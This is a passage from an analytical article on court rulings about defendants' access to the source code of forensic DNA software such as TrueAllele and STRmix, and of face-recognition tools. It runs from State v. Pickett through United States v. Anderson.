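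As EFF acknowledged, only the defence team would get access to the code, not the public. The judges added that prosecutors would have an equal interest in seeing the code if a defendant used TrueAllele to prove his innocence.

### The State's objections

On 16 February 2021, Hudson County prosecutors asked the judges to reconsider. According to Cybergenetics' *Hudson County files motion for reconsideration in New Jersey TrueAllele source code* (2021), they argued that testing, not code review, had found the problems in STRmix and FST, that the relevant scientific community had denounced PCAST's report, and that the judges had wrongly discounted hearings in other states.

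The State was right about STRmix. The judges conceded in the body of the opinion that testing had found the errors first, although their introduction credits the release of the source code. The State's complaint about PCAST was weaker, because the critics it cited were mainly the FBI, the Justice Department and forensic practitioners, whose methods the council had been assessing. The judges denied the motion on 2 March.

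The State then turned to the New Jersey Supreme Court, where one justice temporarily halted the ruling. Amanda Schwartz, a deputy attorney general, supported the State's request for an appeal in *Brief and Appendix on Behalf of the Attorney General Amicus Curiae*. She accused the appeals judges of demanding proof that TrueAllele was infallible. She also disputed their statement that FST "had to be eliminated," because New York's laboratory said it had adopted newer methods to keep up with changing FBI standards and a state oversight panel had found no significant malfunctions.

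Schwartz's most damaging claim was that the judges had misquoted Adams. They had quoted him as saying he found issues in STRmix's code that "negatively affected the functioning of the software". According to Schwartz, he had testified in the Washington case, the supposed source of the quotation, only that he had learned important things from the code. She added that he had admitted there to having no background in statistics, mathematics or biology, and that nobody had cross-examined him in Pickett. If the Supreme Court was not satisfied that TrueAllele was generally accepted, she wanted it to send the case back for testimony from both experts. The appeal judges had already said that the State never asked for such testimony when it had the chance.

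Schwartz also warned that the ruling's influence was already spreading. Within a month, defence lawyers in a child-pornography case had cited it in two letters seeking the source code of software unrelated to DNA.

In *State v. Pickett* (2021), the New Jersey Supreme Court refused on 9 April 2021 to hear the appeal, add to the record or grant a further stay. This left the order to disclose the code in force, although such a refusal does not endorse the lower court's decision.

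### No known result from the code review

The April order is the last readily available court record of the case. There appears to be no published account of whether Adams inspected the code, what he found, how the Frye hearing ended or whether a jury convicted Pickett.

The Markup's *Powerful DNA Software Used in Hundreds of Criminal Cases Faces New Scrutiny* (March 2021) reported that the defence teams in Pickett's case and the federal case in Pennsylvania had won the right to an electronic copy that they could run and test. This does not show what they did with it. Perlin mentions in a 2026 column, Forensic Magazine's *How Courts Decide When Computer DNA Evidence is Reliable*, that defence experts once inspected TrueAllele's code for a week, but he does not name the case or describe any findings. Pickett is therefore a precedent for access but provides no evidence about whether TrueAllele's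 code contains serious errors.

### Face recognition and State v. Arteaga

Two years later the ruling helped Francisco Arteaga, whom police had identified as a suspect in an armed robbery through a face-recognition search. EPIC's *NJ Court Says Defendant Entitled to Detailed Discovery* (2023) explains that the New York police ran the search for investigators in New Jersey. The trial judge had refused most of the information Arteaga's lawyers requested about the system and its use.

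In the appeal, EPIC, EFF and NACDL's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2022) described the many points at which a face search can go wrong. The Appellate Division reversed on 7 June 2023, and NACDL's *New Jersey v. Arteaga Appellate Decision* reports that the judges cited the brief and adopted many of its arguments. The judges applied Pickett's test and found that Arteaga had shown a particularized need for all thirteen items on his list, including the source code. They also relied on Brady v. Maryland, the 1963 Supreme Court decision that requires prosecutors to disclose evidence favourable to the accused. The ruling extended Pickett from expert evidence at trial to a tool that police had used to find a suspect.

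The New Jersey Supreme Court limited that extension in State v. Miles in June 2026. Tybear Miles's lawyer had copied Arteaga's thirteen requests word for word, and the trial judge had granted them all. Fasciale declined to make the list a checklist for every case. Prosecutors had to identify the face-recognition tools and disclose how police had used them, which mattered because one search had ranked Miles only eighth among ten possible matches. But the court found the order to produce source code premature, because Miles acknowledged that he did not yet know whether he needed it and had no equivalent of Adams's declaration. He can ask again once he knows more about the system.

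## What other courts decided on access and on reliability

Outside New Jersey, prosecutors have won most of the litigation over TrueAllele and STRmix. In many of these cases, though, the judges decided either whether the defence could see the code or whether the jury could hear the result, but not both.

| Case | Court | Year | Software | EFF's role | Access ruling | Reliability ruling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
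| Commonwealth v. Foley | Pennsylvania Superior Court | 2012 | TrueAllele | None | No order; code not needed for validation | Admission upheld |
| People v. Superior Court (Chubbs) | California Court of Appeal | 2015 | TrueAllele | None | Disclosure order overturned | None |
| People v. Superior Court (Dominguez) | California Court of Appeal | 2018 | STRmix | None | Disclosure order overturned | None |
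| People v. Johnson | California Court of Appeal | 2019 | TrueAllele | Amicus brief | Not reached | Not reached |
| State v. Pickett | New Jersey Appellate Division | 2021 | TrueAllele | Amicus brief | Disclosure ordered | Left to trial judge |
| United States v. Ellis | Federal district court, western Pennsylvania | 2021 | TrueAllele | Amicus brief | Disclosure ordered | None; guilty plea |
| People v. Davis | California Court of Appeal | 2022 | STRmix | Amicus brief | Not reached | Generally accepted |
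| People v. Wakefield | New York Court of Appeals | 2022 | TrueAllele | None | Refusal upheld | Generally accepted |
| State v. Caneiro | New Jersey trial court | 2025 | STRmix | None | Two reviews under protective orders | Reliable |
| Louisiana v. Dyson | Louisiana Supreme Court | 2025 | TrueAllele | None | Not reported | Admission upheld |
| United States v. Anderson | Third Circuit | 2026 | TrueAllele | None | Code not needed to show reliability | Reliable |

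### Foley and the refusals that followed

The refusals go back to the Pennsylvania Superior Court's *Commonwealth v. Foley* (2012). Foley, who had been convicted of murder, argued on appeal that the trial judge should have excluded Perlin's testimony. The appeal judges replied that scientists can validate a program without public source code, and that nobody could market TrueAllele if it were available for free. They were deciding whether the jury should have heard the testimony, not whether Foley's experts could read the code in confidence. The concern about marketing does not justify refusing access to a defendant who will accept a protective order.

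Other judges nevertheless used Foley to refuse access. The California Court of Appeal did so, for example, in *The People v. The Superior Court of Los Angeles County* (2015), usually known as Chubbs. Prosecutors had charged Martell Chubbs with the 1977 murder of a 17-year-old in Long Beach. A private laboratory matched him to a DNA profile that about one in 10,000 African Americans would share, and TrueAllele then produced a ratio of 1.62 quintillion. His lawyers wanted the code to help explain the difference between the two figures.

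The trial judge ordered disclosure, relying on Chubbs's right to confront witnesses. In August 2014 Perlin brought an encrypted copy of the code to court. When the judge said that some of the code would be revealed at trial even under a protective order, prosecutors refused to hand it over, and the judge excluded the TrueAllele result. EFF later asked for the same remedy in its own cases.

The appeal judges overturned the disclosure order because Chubbs had not made a "particularized showing" that the code was relevant and necessary. His expert had declared that access was the only satisfactory way to check the analysis, but had not explained how he would use the code. The court in Pickett applied a similar test, and Adams's detailed declaration met it. But the California judges also agreed with Foley that nobody needs the code to judge TrueAllele's reliability, so a better declaration might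 not have changed the result for Chubbs.

A San Diego defendant won a trial court order for the STRmix program, its source code and its developers' internal validation studies. In *California v. Superior Court (Dominguez)* (2018), the California Court of Appeal told the trial court to deny the request for all three.

### EFF's two California cases

Billy Ray Johnson's trial judge refused him access to TrueAllele's code, partly because his lawyers filed no expert declaration. He had a better argument on appeal because Perlin and Garett Sugimoto, an analyst at the county crime laboratory, had both run the evidence through TrueAllele and reported different results. For one shirt stain, Perlin's ratio was 740 million and Sugimoto's was between 43 and 100 million, depending on the reference population. Some other differences came only from different reporting rules. For a purse strap, for instance,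 Perlin reported a ratio of 43, whereas Sugimoto called any result that weak inconclusive.

In *The People v. Billy Ray Johnson, Jr* (2019), the California Court of Appeal said Johnson had made "a strong showing" of arguably inconsistent results, and that the software was the most likely place to find an explanation. But the court declined to decide whether he should have been given the code, because it thought the other evidence was overwhelming and any error was therefore harmless. Phone records put him near one victim's home soon after the attack, and ordinary DNA analysis had linked him to a zip tie, as his own expert agreed. The court thanked EFF and the other amici for "excellent briefing" but expressed no opinion on when a defendant should get the code.

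EFF filed a brief for Alvin Davis, which it announced as support for his right to inspect STRmix's code. The brief had even less chance of success because Davis had never asked for the code at trial and did not claim a right to it on appeal. The California Court of Appeal refused to consider EFF's argument for that reason in *People v. Davis* (2022). The court also noted that both sides agreed a defendant could get the code under a non-disclosure agreement.

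The judges did rule on reliability, under California's version of the Frye standard. Forty-four laboratories were using STRmix by the December 2017 hearing, at which the defence called no witnesses. The judges found the program generally accepted and were not persuaded by Pickett that software engineers also had to accept it. They published this part of the opinion, making it a precedent that can spare later trial judges in California a new hearing on general acceptance. The case set no precedent on access.

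### The federal order in United States v. Ellis

EFF had more success in Lafon Ellis's case. In January 2021 Donetta Ambrose, a federal judge in Pittsburgh, cancelled parts of his subpoena to Cybergenetics but postponed her decision on the source code. The company said it would not disclose the code. On 26 February, 23 days after the Pickett ruling, Ambrose let the subpoena's demand for the code stand.

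Her order in *United States v. Lafon Ellis* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Pennsylvania, 2021) is short. She wrote that the DNA evidence was central to the case and that she had considered Perlin's declaration and the amicus brief. She found *Pickett* persuasive though not binding, and quoted its statement that "fundamental due process and fairness demand access". She also applied *United States v. Nixon* (1974), the Supreme Court decision that governs subpoenas in federal criminal cases, and required a protective order. She did not mention the Confrontation Clause.

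EFF said the ruling was the first by a federal court on the issue, but that overlooks Caproni's 2016 order to disclose FST's code. Matthews (2022), one of Ellis's experts, made the narrower, safer claim in *Litigating DNA Software Panel* that the ruling was the first federal order to disclose TrueAllele's code.

Besides the source code, the protective order covered third-party software, development documents, records of bugs and crashes during the developmental validation study, and records of unexpected results such as false inclusions. According to Matthews, the experts received much less than that. They got one computer that ran TrueAllele but did not let them see how it worked, and another that held the source code. Some of the source files and many of the third-party components were missing, the folder structure was gone, and there were no instructions for building the program. The experts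 never managed to build a working version, so they could not follow Ellis's data through the code step by step.

Prosecutors replied that the experts could test individual functions or run public data through the working copy. Matthews objected that nobody knows the correct likelihood ratio for a sample, so the program could hardly fail such a test. She, like the New Jersey judges who made a similar point in Pickett, underrated tests on known non-contributors. She argued more convincingly that the experts could not confirm that the running program came from the code they were reading. A matching version number does not prove this, since a programmer can change the code without changing the number.

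Cybergenetics (2022) described such requests as "escalating demands" that started with reading the code and ended with rebuilding the entire system. The defence's requests did grow. But code that experts cannot run is much less useful for finding faults, and Matthews saw no reason why building the program would put the company's secrets at more risk than reading it.

Ellis pleaded guilty, so no appeals court reviewed the order. The defence experts reviewed TrueAllele but have not publicly identified a fault in it. They may have found none, they may have been unable to look properly, or the protective order may have kept them from saying.

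### Confrontation in People v. Wakefield

New York's highest court considered the confrontation argument in the case of John Wakefield, whom prosecutors had charged with murder and robbery. When Coccoma (2015) considered the evidence before trial in *People v Wakefield*, Wakefield objected to what TrueAllele did with the data but did not claim that the laboratory work was novel.

The New York Court of Appeals affirmed Wakefield's conviction in 2022. It accepted TrueAllele under the Frye standard and held that his right to confront witnesses did not entitle him to the source code. Perlin, who developed TrueAllele, had testified in person, which made the confrontation argument harder to win. The argument might be stronger where the only witness is a laboratory analyst who runs the program and cannot explain how it was written.

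The judges in Chubbs, citing California's Supreme Court, had doubted that the Confrontation Clause gives defendants any right to obtain material before trial. Four justices had expressed the same doubt in Ritchie. EFF's due process argument avoids that problem, and Ambrose also relied on due process.

### State v. Caneiro: a full hearing after two code reviews

The fullest court test of STRmix came in New Jersey. In November 2018, emergency workers at a house fire in Colts Neck found the bodies of Keith Caneiro, his wife and their two children. Prosecutors charged Keith's brother, Paul. A private laboratory, Bode Technology, used STRmix on thirteen items, and the state police later analyzed two samples with a newer version.

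Caneiro's lawyers, who included Tamar Lerer from the Pickett appeal, moved to exclude the results in March 2022. The two sides agreed on a protective order that August, and Nathan Adams spent three days reviewing the older version's code in November. While the defence was still preparing its reports, the New Jersey Supreme Court decided State v. Olenowski (2023), which replaced the Frye standard in criminal cases with one close to Daubert. A second protective order, in April 2024, allowed review of the newer version.

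The hearing in *State of New Jersey v. Paul Caneiro* took twelve days in late 2024, with seven expert witnesses for the State and five for the defence. On 6 March 2025, Lemieux (2025) found STRmix reliable in general, in both laboratories, and in this case.

The code reviews did little to help Caneiro. Adams could not build a working copy of the software, which had also happened in Ellis. This time the judge blamed the expert, finding that Adams had not told STRmix's developers about the problem or alerted the court. Another defence expert, Paul Martin, had trouble with the newer version, asked the developers for help and got it. Adams hinted that earlier reviews had found serious flaws but said confidentiality terms prevented him from describing them. The judge gave Adams's opinions minimal weight.

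Martin looked at both versions and called the code "professional". His main technical concern was that the older version lacked SafeMath, a feature that guards against overflows like the one on STRmix's own list of faults. But Martin was not looking for bugs, and had read only parts of the code closely. Lemieux gave his evidence significant weight but described most of it as superficial impressions. Elsewhere the judge wrote that the defence's computer scientists had looked at STRmix's supporting documents and "gone no further", which is unfair to Martin because he had also looked at the code.

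Some of the defence's objections did not concern code. Keith Inman, a forensic scientist, said he would not calculate a likelihood ratio for a mixture of relatives' DNA, where a comparison with a stranger can overstate the evidence against the defendant. The judge held that STRmix was capable of analysing all the samples and left the remaining doubts to cross-examination.

A jury convicted Caneiro on every count in February 2026, after less than five hours of deliberation. In *State of New Jersey v. Paul Caneiro*, Lemieux (2026) denied a new trial on 23 April and set sentencing for 19 May. The dispute over STRmix had taken three years, much of it spent waiting for defence reports, but Caneiro's experts saw the code under terms both sides could accept, and there were no reports of harm to its makers.

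### Reliability rulings in other courts

Most appeals courts have accepted the software as reliable. In United States v. Gissantaner (2021), the federal Sixth Circuit reversed a trial judge who had excluded STRmix. In Louisiana v. Corlious Dyson, the state Supreme Court upheld a ruling for TrueAllele in about September 2025, according to Cybergenetics' *Appellate Decisions* (2026). The company counts nine appellate decisions on TrueAllele's reliability, all favourable. The count omits Pickett and Johnson, which did not decide reliability. In Beasley, the federal Fourth Circuit did not decide the source code question.

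The Ninth Circuit reached the opposite result in United States v. Russell (2024), a nonprecedential opinion. The trial judge had admitted STRmix evidence without a Daubert hearing, and the appeals court held that this error was not harmless. It relied largely on the 2021 draft of the NIST review and its criticism that too little data was public.

### What United States v. Anderson decided

The most important federal ruling on TrueAllele came from the Third Circuit on 26 March 2026. Hunter Anderson had been in a bedroom where Pennsylvania police found a bag containing a gun and his identity card. The state laboratory could not determine whether his DNA was on the gun, but TrueAllele gave a likelihood ratio of 11.5 trillion. After a two-day Daubert hearing, the trial judge ruled the TrueAllele result admissible. Anderson pleaded guilty but kept his right to appeal that ruling.

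Bove, writing for three judges, found that every Daubert factor favoured the government. Prosecutors had produced 42 validation studies, eight of them peer-reviewed, and Perlin had helped write seven of those eight. The New Jersey judges had treated a similar record as a reason for outside review, but Bove thought it enough that the journals' anonymous reviewers were independent. He also disagreed with the New Jersey judges about which experts must accept the program. He considered forensic DNA identification the relevant field, and saw no clear stopping point if computer scientists had a say whenever a science uses software.

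The error rates need more caution than he gave them. The false-positive rate of 0.005 per cent, or one in 20,000, comes from a 2014 study of Virginia casework that Perlin conducted with the state's forensic laboratory. It is evidence of how the program performs on similar samples. Perlin also used the size of the program's likelihood ratio to estimate the chance of error in Anderson's own case at about one in 146 trillion. Nobody could run enough tests to measure such a rate, and the estimate assumes that the program calculated the ratio correctly, which Anderson disputed.

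On the source code, Bove reasoned that a method is testable if the other side can try to prove it wrong. Anderson's lawyers had the algorithm, a log of changes to the code, a computer running TrueAllele and about 27,000 DNA profiles to test it with. Cybergenetics had also run the evidence through five other programs, which gave similar ratios. That agreement is good evidence against a gross error in this case. Bove also suggested that the defence could have compared the change log with the other programs' code. This argument is weaker, because another program's code can't reveal a mistake in TrueAllele's.

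He also counted it against Anderson that one of the defense experts had read the code in Ellis and still could not point to a specific fault. Anderson's lawyers had not asked the Ellis court to relax its protective order so that the expert could say more. It was fair to criticize their preparation, but the episode also shows how such an order can prevent a later defendant from learning what an earlier defendant's expert found.

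Bove held that the government can prove reliability under Rule 702, the federal rule on expert evidence, without disclosing the source code. "Daubert is not a criminal discovery device," he wrote. He did not reject a constitutional right to the code. He said he took Anderson's concerns about fairness seriously but thought other rules addressed them, including Rule 16 and the prosecution's duty to disclose favourable evidence. Those rules do not cover code that only Cybergenetics holds. Bove did not discuss a subpoena to the company, which is how Ellis obtained the code.

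McConnell, a lawyer who writes about product-liability cases, approved of most of the opinion but was uneasy about this part. He argued that a protective order could have met the company's concerns, and that without the code, the expert's testimony rests on "a black box."

Ambrose's order in Ellis therefore survives. Bove noted that the Third Circuit had never had the chance to review it, but he dismissed Anderson's request as a "blanket demand" and a "fishing expedition". A defendant in the circuit who wants the code would now do well to use a subpoena, argue due process, and file a declaration as specific as the one Adams wrote for Pickett.

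Pickett is a state ruling, and New Jersey's courts do not have to follow the Third Circuit. On reliability, they may find Bove's reasoning persuasive, since Olenowski has moved them towards the federal standard. The test for access remains in use despite that change. Fasciale applied it in Miles in June 2026, three months after Anderson.
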